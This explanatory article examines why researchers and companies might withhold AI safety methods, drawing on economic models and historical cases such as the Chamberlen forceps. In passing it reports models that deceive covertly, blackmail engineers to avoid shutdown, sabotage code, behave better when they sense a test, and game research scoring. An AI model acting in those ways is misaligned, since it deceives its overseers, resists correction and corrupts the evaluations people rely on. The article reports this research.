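# Withholding AI safety solutions for credit, money or leverage

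## What is withheld, and why sharing it benefits everyone

Withholding an AI safety solution means keeping back a method that would make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer in order to gain money, scientific credit, a market lead, or influence over what others do. Both individual researchers and companies can do this. A safety discovery does the most good when everyone who builds AI has it, but much of what the discoverer can earn from it depends on others not having it, which is an old problem in economics.

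Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes AI systems much less likely to deceive their users. The researcher could publish it for any developer to try, or sell it to a company. They could also trade it for something other than money, such as a senior job or a vote on when the company releases its models, or keep it secret.

OpenAI and its partner Apollo Research published a method much like this in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task, in more than 180 test environments unlike the ones used in training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for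 o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

### Solutions, warnings and negative results

This kind of work is part of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, has a similar definition and adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. The condition about checking matters especially for deception, because a model that has learned to be honest only when observed will still get excellent test scores.

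A safety finding is any result relevant to making AI safer, including safety solutions, warnings and negative results. A safety solution is a method that removes or reduces a danger, such as a new training method. A warning is evidence that a danger exists, with or without a remedy. A negative result is evidence that a method fails, or that it works but has a drawback nobody had noticed.

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published four case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying the labels used to monitor AI and coaching whistleblowers. Warnings like this can start the search for a solution. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to that failure in *Teaching Claude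 Why*.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a negative result. It measured how faithfully models carry out a task when the material conflicts with what they have learned to treat as true, and found that more capable and more safety-trained models did worse. In the Llama-3.1 family, the shortfall on conflicting material was 7.2 percentage points for the smaller model and 26.1 for the larger. A developer who does not know this may add more safety training and get a less faithful tool. Withholding failures also wastes other people's time. *Codifying Collegiality*, an article on data sharing in the life sciences, lists duplicated research and unproductive lines of inquiry among the consequences when scientists fail to share.

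A single project can produce all of these, and the OpenAI study did. Besides the method, it includes a warning that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that this recognition by itself lowers the rate of covert behaviour. It also includes a weaker result, in which the same training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations resembling everyday use. OpenAI cautions that this result and the thirtyfold improvement were measured with different methods, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. Withholding even part of such a study can do damage, and a holder who wanted to sell the method would have had an obvious reason to advertise the thirtyfold improvement and leave out the rest.

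### Why knowledge can be kept back at all

Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others, and when it is hard to keep people from using it once it is available. Street lighting is an example.

Knowledge fully meets the first part of the definition. The marginal cost of one more user is zero, according to a Columbia Business School article on intellectual property. If five companies adopt the training method from the opening case, each has the whole method. Each still has to pay for engineers and computing power to apply it, but would pay the same if no other company had it.

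The second part holds only after release. Until then, a researcher can withhold a result by keeping it secret, for instance in a file on a laptop. Archibugi and Filippetti (2015), in *Knowledge as Global Public Good*, describe knowledge as non-excludable "in the long run". They add that those who generate it seldom manage to keep it for their own benefit, because rivals rediscover it and secrets leak.

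Just knowing that something is possible is valuable. P2P Foundation's *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* gives the example of rayon, whose development encouraged other researchers to look for more synthetic fibres by showing that one was feasible. Patents make such information public, so some firms prefer trade secrecy even though it offers less legal protection. An AI company that announced it had nearly eliminated deception in its models, but kept the method secret, would likewise show its rivals that the search was worth funding.

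So withholding usually keeps a method exclusive only for a time. That time may be what matters, though, if developers are releasing more capable models every few months, each without the method. Because a holder can always publish later but can't recall a published method, an undecided holder loses little by waiting, apart from the risk that somebody else publishes first, while the delay harms the people who needed the method.

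The holder of a safety solution is increasingly likely to be a company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that AI companies now do more and more of the safety work that universities might once have done. AI agents can also find solutions. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents proposed training methods and data that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure. Anthropic could have kept the software for running such agents to itself, but released it openly so that others could use it to align their own models.

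### Five companies and one accident

An invented example shows why a company might keep a safety method to itself. Five companies build advanced AI, and a serious accident at any of them hurts them all through lost public trust or sudden restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes the same assumption when it warns that a few high-profile incidents anywhere can create unease that keeps everyone from the benefits of a technology. One of the five invents a safety method that lowers the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point if only the inventor uses it, and by 5 points if all five do. An accident would do 100 units of harm to each company and 10,000 to the rest of the world.

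The inventor gets the first percentage point without telling anyone, so sharing adds 4 percentage points. For the inventor, that is worth 4% of 100, or 4. The five companies together gain 20. The rest of the world gains 4% of 10,000, or 400.

Now suppose the method also gives its inventor a market lead worth 6, because customers will pay more for a system that does not lie to them. By sharing, the inventor would gain 4 and lose 6, so it withholds the method, and the other 416 units of benefit are lost. The company has judged its own interests correctly, and it may still care about safety, since it uses the method itself. If it did share, society would lose less than the full 6, because some of the customers the inventor lost would go to its rivals.

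About 95% of the benefit falls outside the industry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a typical market failure, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and companies may therefore have too little reason to invest in reducing them. If the inventor had to bear 1% of the outside loss from any accident in the industry, its stake would rise from 100 to 200 and its gain from sharing from 4 to 8, so it would publish. Liability for only its own accidents would encourage sharing less, because the accidents that sharing prevents happen at other companies.

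*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a large language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates further down the chain. The inventor among the five companies is in a similar position, because most of the value of its work goes to parties who pay it nothing.

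The shortfall in the example is only 2. Each rival would gain 4 from the method, so one rival could pay the inventor 3 and both would benefit. But each rival would rather another one paid, and a buyer cannot judge a method before seeing it and need not pay afterwards. The inventor might also hold out for far more than 3. The method is worth 16 to the other companies and 400 to everyone else, and a government acting for the public could in principle offer a very large sum. The inventor would then be using the finding as a bargaining chip, to be released only in exchange for money, credit, position or influence.

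A researcher outside all five companies reduces risk by the full 5 points by publishing a solution, and not at all by staying silent. That reduction is worth 25 to the companies and 500 to the rest of the world, but almost none of this value reaches the researcher, who also has no market lead to lose. The researcher's decision is more likely to depend on credit, a fee, a job, or conscience.

#### How large is the lead?

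If the lead is worth less than 4, the inventor publishes without any persuasion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* is fairly optimistic about sharing, and describes much safety research as an "area of mutual interest", where sharing benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. It compares this to the way Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety while competing to sell aircraft. Its examples are mostly risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification mechanisms, and it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

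That optimism seems reasonable for an agreed way of measuring deception, but less so for a method of reducing it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why AI companies leave safety work unpublished, points out that safer models are often more useful, so a company may hesitate to give rivals a technique that, for example, stops models from gaming their training scores instead of doing the task. The training method in the opening case also improves the product, which is a reason to keep it private.

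#### When sharing also speeds up rivals

The arithmetic assumes that the other four companies adopt the method and otherwise carry on as before. If they respond to the news by racing ahead, the added risk could offset some of the 4-point gain. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes a version of this problem for warnings, using the April 2026 announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic disclosed that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which alerted defenders to patch their systems but also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws.

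In Ding's model one laboratory holds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. A warning prompts defenders to act, which lowers a shared accident risk. Dangerous findings are also more common in advanced projects, so the warning hints that the laboratory may be ahead, and a rival may bring forward its next investment. The laboratory publishes when

b − k > K × x

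where b is its benefit from the warning, k the cost of preparing the report, K its loss if the rival speeds up, and x the probability that the rival does so. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead. Whenever there is some chance of pursuit, then, laboratories that are further ahead stay silent more often.

The case for sharing still holds, at least for warnings that a laboratory gives freely. Ding proves that if a safer industry is the laboratory's only reward for speaking, its voluntary warnings lower the overall accident risk even when they provoke a rival into racing. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it would have kept quiet if the racing added more danger than the patching removed. The result comes from a model with two companies, and Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

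Arguments for sharing safety findings do not automatically apply to capability findings, or vice versa. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another theoretical model of competing laboratories, treats publishing the two as separate policies with different effects. Some results are hard to assign to either category.

### Five reasons for silence

A market lead is one reason to withhold a finding. There are at least four others, and they call for different responses. For example, dealing with an extortionist is different from helping an overworked colleague. For each reason, there is a question that helps identify it.

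| Reason for silence | Test question | How it might look in the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Would payment, or some other concession, release it? | The researcher names a price, or asks for a vote on model releases |
| Waiting for credit | Would it come out today if the holder's claim to the discovery were secure? | A finished draft sits in a drawer until a conference accepts it |
| Commercial advantage | Would it come out if no rival could profit from it? | The researcher's employer uses the method and sells its models as the honest ones |
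| Danger | Would it come out if it could do no harm? | The researcher fears that the method could help someone train a better liar |
| Cost of writing up | Would it come out if somebody else did the work? | The code runs, the notes are a mess, and the next project has started |

The payment question needs care because money can end several kinds of withholding. In the five-company example, where the motive was commercial, a fee of 3 would get the method released. A grant for an assistant might get the messy notes released. Bargaining can be recognized by the size of the demand and the basis for it. A company that asks for 3 is covering a loss of 2 plus a little extra. A holder who asks for 300, on the ground that the world stands to lose more, is basing the price on the danger to other people.

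Of all the reasons for withholding a method, danger is the one that payment should affect least. A researcher who says a method is too dangerous to publish but would sell it to any bidder has some other motive. Selling or giving it to a vetted recipient who can use it safely is consistent with real concern about harm, and in that case the conditions of the transfer are better evidence of the researcher's motive than the price.

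Two of the researcher's options in the opening case, selling the method and trading it for a job or a vote on model releases, are forms of bargaining. Wanting a vote may be more public-spirited than wanting a fee, but in both cases the researcher withholds the method until somebody agrees to the terms.

Silence is harder to interpret. Danger seems a weak reason to withhold a method that makes models more honest, though it has some merit. OpenAI warned that training against scheming, which it defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, may remove the behaviour or may only teach a model to conceal it better, and that the two outcomes look alike from outside. Other developers would need to know this before trying something similar, which is a reason to publish the warning along with the method. A method that also made models more capable would raise a more serious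 worry about speeding up AI development in general.

The effort needed to make research publishable deserves more weight than it usually gets as a reason safety work goes unshared. The OpenAI study drew on two organisations, and separate researchers built the test environments so that the results would not depend on the training material. A lone researcher with a promising result might need months to produce evidence that strangers should trust. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to publish and results too incremental to seem worth a paper, probably explain most of the safety work that companies leave unpublished. This is a guess, and the essay expresses much less confidence about the reasons than about the fact that companies keep some safety research internal. It calls withholding research for commercial reasons "safety hoarding".

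People who withhold results usually have more than one reason. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) describes a survey of academic geneticists, about 30% of whom had withheld results from other academic scientists before publication at least once in the previous three years. Of those who had, 67% said protecting their own ability to publish was "very important", 75% said the same of protecting their students' ability to publish, and 21% said so of honouring agreements with industry sponsors. More than two-thirds rated the extra effort of sharing as at least moderately important. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many respondents must have had several reasons. The answers are self-reports from a different field and era, and people may find it easier to admit to protecting a student than to protecting a patent.

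Outsiders have even less evidence for judging companies' motives. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, including security and intellectual property, but that this silence can also hide problematic practices such as the use of unlicensed material. It is no easier for outsiders to tell why a company withholds a safety method. "We are not releasing this for safety reasons" may be true and also protect a lead worth 6, and the person saying it may not know which consideration decided the matter. The test questions are about what a holder would do in other circumstances, and usually only the holder can answer them. Outsiders often do not know that there is anything to ask about. In Ding's model, a laboratory cannot tell whether its rival has found a danger and kept it quiet or has found nothing.

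## Why a safety solution is hard to sell

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make AI systems less deceptive and decides to sell it. A company that would benefit greatly from the method may still refuse to pay, because it cannot judge the method before seeing it.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow noted in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that information costs little to pass on. If telling one more person costs nothing, society does best when the information is free to everyone who can use it. But an inventor who gives it away earns nothing from it, and so has no financial reason to do the research. To the extent that the inventor does charge, people underuse the information, because any price turns away someone whom it would have cost nothing to tell.

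Charging for a safety solution is difficult because, without legal protection, a single buyer can end the seller's monopoly by copying the information and passing it on. The owner could instead be its only user, but this is wasteful for society and may not earn the owner much, since others may be better placed to use it. An independent alignment researcher is an extreme case because they have no advanced model to apply the method to.

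Arrow expected patents and similar laws to help only partly. Using information productively reveals some of it, employees take it with them when they change firms, and it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. A company that had seen a training method could change a few details and claim, perhaps truthfully, that its own staff had been working on something similar.

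A buyer can learn the value of information only by acquiring it, and by then has it without paying. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox", and it is now usually known as the disclosure paradox. He thought buyers might rely instead on the average value of past information of the same kind. That would overprice worthless ideas and underprice good ones, so the people with the best ideas would have the most reason to stay out of the market. If ninety-nine of every hundred claimed alignment solutions turned out to be wrong, the holder of the correct one could expect an offer of about 1% of its worth.

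People still sell ideas despite the paradox. *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, a 2012 law article by Michael Burstein, argues that the paradox treats an idea as a single unit that its owner must either hide or hand over. Information has parts, some easier to keep back than others, and inventors in software and biotechnology trade it through contracts, professional norms and other business strategies, often with little reliance on patents. Burstein was arguing against using the paradox to justify stronger patents, but his reasoning also suggests that the holder of a safety solution can choose how much of it to show.

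### Giving away part of the idea

In *The Sale of Ideas*, Anton and Yao (2002) worked out how much of an idea a seller has to show. They assumed that the seller has no patent or other legal protection, and that no court can establish who told what to whom.

In their model, know-how is measured by the chance it gives a firm of successfully developing a product. Two rival buyers each start with know-how α, and the seller has know-how θ, which may be larger. A firm that succeeds alone earns Π, but if both succeed, competition drives their profits to zero. The seller also has wealth L that it can put at risk.

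1. The seller learns θ, which nobody else can observe.
2. The seller reveals a part of its know-how, r, to both buyers. Either may use it for nothing.
3. Each buyer offers a contract. Because no court could verify a clause about the idea itself, the contract depends only on the buyer's later profit. It sets one payment for the case where that buyer alone succeeds and another for every other case. The second may be negative, so that the seller pays the buyer, but never more than L.
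4. The seller accepts one offer and reveals the rest to that buyer alone.
5. Each firm succeeds or fails, and the payments follow.

Competition between the buyers pushes the price of the undisclosed part up to its full value, so the seller earns (θ − r) × Π. The seller would therefore like r to be small. But a seller with less to offer could copy a small disclosure, so r has to be large enough to make copying unprofitable. When L is less than αΠ, Anton and Yao find that the seller discloses

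r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ)) × θ

and keeps a fraction L/(αΠ) of the value that its know-how adds.

Suppose sole success is worth $100 million, each buyer starts with a 20% chance of it, and the seller's full method would raise that to 60%. The know-how adds up to $40 million of value. The seller's share of that depends on its wealth:

| Wealth the seller can put at risk | Chance of success from the free part | Seller's expected earnings |
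|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 60% (the whole method) | Almost nothing |
| $2 million | 56% | $4 million |
| $10 million | 40% | $20 million |
| $20 million | 20% (nothing the buyers lacked) | $40 million |

A seller's wealth matters because it can serve as a bond. In the $2 million case, the seller receives about $20.7 million if the buyer alone succeeds and forfeits its $2 million otherwise. The full method gives a 26.4% chance that the buyer alone succeeds, so the seller can expect $4 million. A seller whose know-how runs out at 56%, and who has shown everything but pretends to have more, has a 24.6% chance and can expect $3.6 million. It could have earned exactly that honestly by disclosing less, so it gains nothing by bluffing. A seller with no money to lose can't offer this assurance, so it has to prove its claim by showing the whole method, and then has nothing left to sell. An inventor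 who spends all their money on the invention ends up in this position. Anton and Yao suggest going to market earlier, or finding a backer such as a venture capitalist before approaching a buyer.

A penniless seller can also tell one buyer everything for free, then ask for payment not to tell that buyer's competitor. Anton and Yao (2005) summarize this earlier "blackmail" model of theirs in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*. The threat works because the competitor would pay for the idea too. If the first buyer offers less than roughly what a firm earns when two share the market, the seller does better by selling to the competitor. The threat doesn't work if two firms sharing the market would earn nothing, as in the 2002 model.

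In both models, a successful sale leaves one company with the whole method. In the earlier example of five AI companies, the other four would go without it, and the public would lose most of the benefit. In the blackmail version, the seller threatens to spread the method and the buyer pays to prevent that, even though everyone else needs the method to spread.

The 2002 model also relies on two conditions that alignment may not meet. First, the buyer must be unable to work out the missing part from the free part. A large AI company with its own alignment team, and AI agents to run experiments, might well work it out. Second, there must be an outcome that a court can check. Profit would do for a method with commercial appeal, such as one that lets a company sell more honest models, but a method for preventing catastrophe has no such measure. Suppose the method lowers the chance of catastrophe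 from 10% to 4%, and the buyer agrees to pay only if no catastrophe happens. A seller with a worthless method would still earn the fee 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a seller with a real one. To deter bluffers, the contract would have to make the seller forfeit more than nine times the fee if a catastrophe happened. A genuine seller could accept up to 24 times the fee, so such a contract is possible in theory. But for a fee of $1 million, the seller would have to put more than $9 million at stake, perhaps for years, and someone would have to be able to collect it after the catastrophe.

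### Private gain from knowing early

Arrow's argument suggests that inventors earn too little. But in 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that some knowledge is worth far more to its holder than to society. In his example, everybody owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if conditions are good and 80 units if they are bad. One person learns privately that conditions will be good. He sells his 80 units of bad-conditions claims, which only he knows are worthless, at the going price of 0.5 and uses the proceeds to buy 133 more units of good-conditions claims at 0.3. His entire gain comes from the people who traded without knowing. If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have changed but nobody would have had any more corn, so the community should have paid nothing to hear it.

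Hirshleifer's result is weaker when people can act on the news, for instance by investing differently, and people can act on a safety method. But the distinction between two kinds of gain still applies. An invention's technological effects are real improvements, while its pecuniary effects only transfer wealth by changing prices. In the five-company example, part of the market lead worth 6 comes from customers who leave rivals. A holder can therefore have a strong motive to keep a method exclusive even when exclusivity creates very little value for anyone else.

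Hirshleifer also saw that an informed person would struggle to sell foreknowledge, since "anyone could claim to have such knowledge". Speculating on the knowledge avoids the need to convince a buyer and gives the holder a reason to publish. Eli Whitney spent years trying, largely without success, to enforce the patent on his cotton gin. Hirshleifer suggests that he could have profited instead by speculating on the gin's effects on the prices of cotton and cotton-growing land. Where insider-trading law allowed it, the holder of a safety method could likewise buy shares in the companies it would help most and then release the method to everyone. The profit would be limited by the holder's own capital, and it would be uncertain because share prices move for many other reasons, just as Whitney could not be sure that cotton would become cheaper.

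### Why inspecting the method is not enough

An alignment method is harder to value than the information in Arrow's paradox, which a buyer can value once they have seen it. A buyer could read the whole method and still not know whether it will work on the systems that matter most, those more capable than any that exist today.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether a safety solution works. Nobody can safely put a very advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models built with a known flaw, and readings of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how well these proxies predict what the system would do in that position, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement of this kind is systematically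 flawed. Several favourable results may also share a hidden assumption, which would make ten of them much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Other fields correct such errors by trial and error, but in alignment the correction could come after a developer has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with research done by AI agents, but they say the same errors occur in human research.

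The proxies are even weaker when models can tell that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

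Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use and found that all six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, whether accurately or not, made a large one. These results may fit with peralice's, since the added line hinted at what the test measured. Either way, a buyer who sees good test scores doesn't know how far to adjust them, or in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the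 model made, but the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour overall.

It may be impossible to keep models from suspecting some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

The evidence is better for current models. In automated auditing, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. *Alignment is not solved*, a 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic, describes this as very imperfect but the best measure available. By that measure, models improved a great deal during 2025, often through simple changes to their training. A seller could plausibly show a company that a method improves its present models, which may be enough to justify a price. Leike's confidence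 does not extend to models whose actions people can no longer understand. He writes that aligning those would be more like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Even the seller may not know whether an alignment solution works. They may have a real solution, may be bluffing, or may sincerely believe in a method that fails. The last case is the hardest for a buyer to guard against. Requiring a bond deters sellers who know they are bluffing, but it does not deter a sincere, mistaken researcher, who will happily stake everything on the method.

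### What a seller can prove

The holder's easiest option is to leave a sealed write-up with a lawyer or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that anyone can later check against the document but that doesn't reveal its contents. This proves that the holder had that exact document at the time, which would help in a later dispute about credit or copying, but it doesn't show that the solution works.

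A confidentiality agreement lets the buyer examine the method before paying, in exchange for a promise not to use or repeat what it sees. The agreement is meant to protect the seller and offers no evidence about the method itself. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, doubt that it protects the seller well, because the seller has to detect misuse, collect evidence and win in court. Anton and Yao point out that an idea's origin is especially hard to establish if the buyer could plausibly have developed it alone. A company with its own alignment researchers usually could have. Such a company also has a reason not to sign, because it might later face a claim over something its own staff were about to finish.

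The two sides could instead appoint an examiner they both trust to read the method and tell the buyer whether to pay. But the examiner would then know the secret and be unable to forget it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates the value of forgetting with a spy who wants to sell a list of agents' names to the other side. The buyer won't pay before checking the names and has no need to pay afterwards. If the buyer could check the names and reliably forget them whenever the deal fell through, the trade could go ahead.

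Unlike a person, a software agent might be able to promise to forget what it has seen. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) tested a simulated marketplace in which AI agents inspected information for their clients and forgot whatever they did not buy, and buyers got better results when their agents could inspect. Stephenson and colleagues propose running such agents inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner cannot see into. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent. If they agree on a price, the system releases the payment and the invention together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. In their model, a seller who could realise a share s of the invention's value on their own receives (1 + s)/2 of that value. A researcher with no money and no use for the method would get half, compared with almost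 nothing in the partial-disclosure model.

That result requires the hardware to be secure enough to protect such a valuable secret, and Schlegel and Sun list several kinds of attack that researchers have demonstrated on such systems. It also requires the agents to be able to assess the invention, which is a bigger obstacle for alignment because no examiner, human or machine, can apply a test that does not exist. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A trusted examiner can still catch obvious nonsense, check that the experiments took place, and confirm that the code does what the seller says.

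The most persuasive evidence is probably a demonstration on a test model. The seller could apply the method privately and let the buyer try the altered model without revealing how it was made. But success on one model may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97. Their best method then scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use. Anthropic thinks this may be because it used simple scoring and tried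 only one idea.

A company that had bought the method because of the 0.97 would have been disappointed, even though nobody had lied to it. Some of the agents in the study also gamed the scoring, for instance by ignoring the teacher and having the strong model pick the most common answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts. A buyer can protect itself against such tricks by choosing the model and running tests the seller has never seen, but a demonstration still leaves questions open. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it checked for damage to only a few of the models' abilities.

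### When the threat to withhold is empty

If the buyer refuses, the holder can still publish the method for free. The threat to withhold it is credible only if the holder would have a reason to keep it secret after a refusal, and that can be calculated.

Take the method that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%. Suppose its holder values escaping catastrophe at $10 million, counting their own life and whatever they care about in other people's. Publishing is then worth 6% of $10 million, or $600,000, to the holder. If publishing would also cost them $300,000 in private use, such as consulting work that depends on nobody else having the method, they would still come out $300,000 ahead without any payment from the buyer. A buyer who knows this can refuse to pay and wait for the holder to publish.

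Now suppose the holder thinks it 80% likely that others will find the method in time anyway. Publishing makes a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases, so it is worth $120,000. That is less than the $300,000 of private use, so the holder would withhold the method, and the threat is credible. In general, a holder will withhold after a refusal when

F > (1 − q) × d × V

where F is what publication forfeits, q the chance that others find the method in time, d the reduction in risk and V the value the holder places on escaping catastrophe. In this example the threat becomes credible once q passes 50%. If q is zero, it is credible only when V is below $5 million.

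| Holder | Value of publishing | What publishing forfeits | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the danger and expects nobody else to find the method | $600,000 | $300,000 | Publishes |
| Thinks rediscovery 80% likely | $120,000 | $300,000 | Withholds |
| Thinks the method only cuts the risk from 1% to 0.4% | $60,000 | $300,000 | Withholds |
| Has another buyer offering $700,000 for exclusive use | $600,000 | $700,000 | Sells to the other buyer |

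The people who can bargain are therefore those who doubt the danger, expect rediscovery or have somewhere else to sell. A researcher who believes that only the method can prevent disaster has almost no bargaining power, at least against a buyer who knows the researcher believes this. Companies can meet the condition more easily because they have more to forfeit. The inventor in the five-company example would withhold the method whether or not anyone tried to bargain.

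Expecting rediscovery makes the threat credible only if the holder can collect most of the private benefit before somebody else publishes. The table's calculation treats the $300,000 from consulting as safe. If that work would end as soon as somebody else published, an 80% chance of rediscovery would cut its expected value to $60,000, and publishing, at $120,000, would again be worth more.

The chance that someone else will find the method also lowers its price. A company that would lose $1 billion in a catastrophe should pay up to $60 million for the method if nobody else will find it, but only $12 million if there is an 80% chance of getting it anyway. If the company also thinks that only one such claim in a hundred is genuine, and has to pay before it can check, it should offer no more than $120,000. The holder who expects rediscovery needs at least $180,000 to make up for publishing,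 so there is no deal, even though the method is real and the company would gain millions from it.

Rediscovery may be quite likely for methods within reach of today's AI agents. The agents in Anthropic's study did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, and they quickly settled on similar ideas when Anthropic did not give them different starting points. AI companies that use similar agents on the same problem could well arrive at the same method. The agents would be less likely to find an idea that depends on an unusual insight.

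An empty threat to withhold a solution can still bring in money if the buyer is unsure what the holder believes. If a company knows that a method works and is worth $60 million to it, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the holder would really withhold it, refusing to pay carries an expected loss of $15 million. This gives a holder who believes in the danger a reason to pretend to doubt it. The holder could also try to make the threat real, for example by signing a contract with a penalty for giving the method away. But a holder who seems not to care about the danger gives the buyer a reason to doubt the danger or the method.

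### The cost of delay

The method protects nobody while the parties bargain over it. If the 6-point reduction in risk is spread evenly over five years, each month of delay gives up a tenth of a percentage point, which no later agreement can recover. That month costs the holder $10,000 by the holder's own valuation. It costs the company with $1 billion at stake $1 million, and it costs the rest of the world, which usually has no part in the negotiations, far more. The losses would be more concentrated if a developer were about to release a powerful model without the method.

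The risk of rediscovery weakens the holder's position, even though these figures suggest that the holder can wait and the company can't. An 80% chance of rediscovery over five years is about 2.6% a month if the risk is constant. A holder hoping for $5 million therefore has an expected loss of around $130,000 a month, far more than the $10,000. The method can also lose its value without being rediscovered, since a technique that works on this year's models may not work on next year's.

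Uncertainty about the holder's intentions makes delay more likely, because the company may wait to see whether the holder gives in and publishes. The holder can prove they are willing to withhold the solution only by withholding it, so each month of silence makes the threat more credible and adds to the harm. Schlegel and Sun describe a similar problem in repeated bargaining, where a reputation for holding firm can prolong wasteful delays.

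An agreement in principle may not end the delay, because the two sides can keep arguing over whether the method meets its terms, as the clockmaker John Harrison and the officials judging his marine chronometer did for decades. A prize, or an escrow account in which a third party holds the money until the method passes a test, could settle the price in advance, but the two sides would still have to agree on the test. Donors asked to fund secret safety research have the same problem.

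## Past cases of life-saving knowledge held for payment

People disputed the price of life-saving knowledge long before AI. An English medical family kept a childbirth instrument secret for about a century. A clockmaker and the British government argued for years over payment for a way to find a ship's position, and Indonesia withheld samples of a deadly influenza virus to get vaccines. The discoverers of insulin, by contrast, sold their patent to a university for a token payment.

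### The Chamberlen forceps

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved blades that close around a baby's head so a doctor can pull the baby out when labour stalls. The Chamberlens, a family of Huguenot surgeons who fled to England in 1569, probably invented them. The earliest evidence suggests that Peter Chamberlen the third had a pair by 1630. According to tradition, the family carried the forceps to a birth in a large gilded box and blindfolded the mother so she would not see them.

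The usual alternative was to fasten hooks in the child's head, as Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past*. In 1672, Peter's son Hugh criticised this practice in the preface to his English translation of a textbook by François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the time. Hugh told readers his family had a better way, but he could not publish it because his father and brothers also made their living from it.

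Two years earlier, Hugh had gone to Paris to sell the secret. Histories usually give his price as 10,000 crowns. As a test, he had to deliver the baby of one of Mauriceau's patients, a very small woman with rickets, a disease that can deform the pelvis. He failed, and the attempt ruptured her uterus and killed her. He left France without selling the secret.

The test was a poor guide to the value of forceps. Forceps can't bring a baby through a pelvis that is much too narrow, but they help in many less extreme cases, none of which the test included. Buyers who had never seen the instrument could not tell whether it was useless in general or only for this patient.

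The Chamberlens also petitioned the House of Commons, lamenting the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinting that they would disclose their method for a sum of money. *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, from the lectures of the physician Robert Gooch, quotes a letter that describes the petition and says it was in a hidden closet in the family's old house in Essex, along with forceps.

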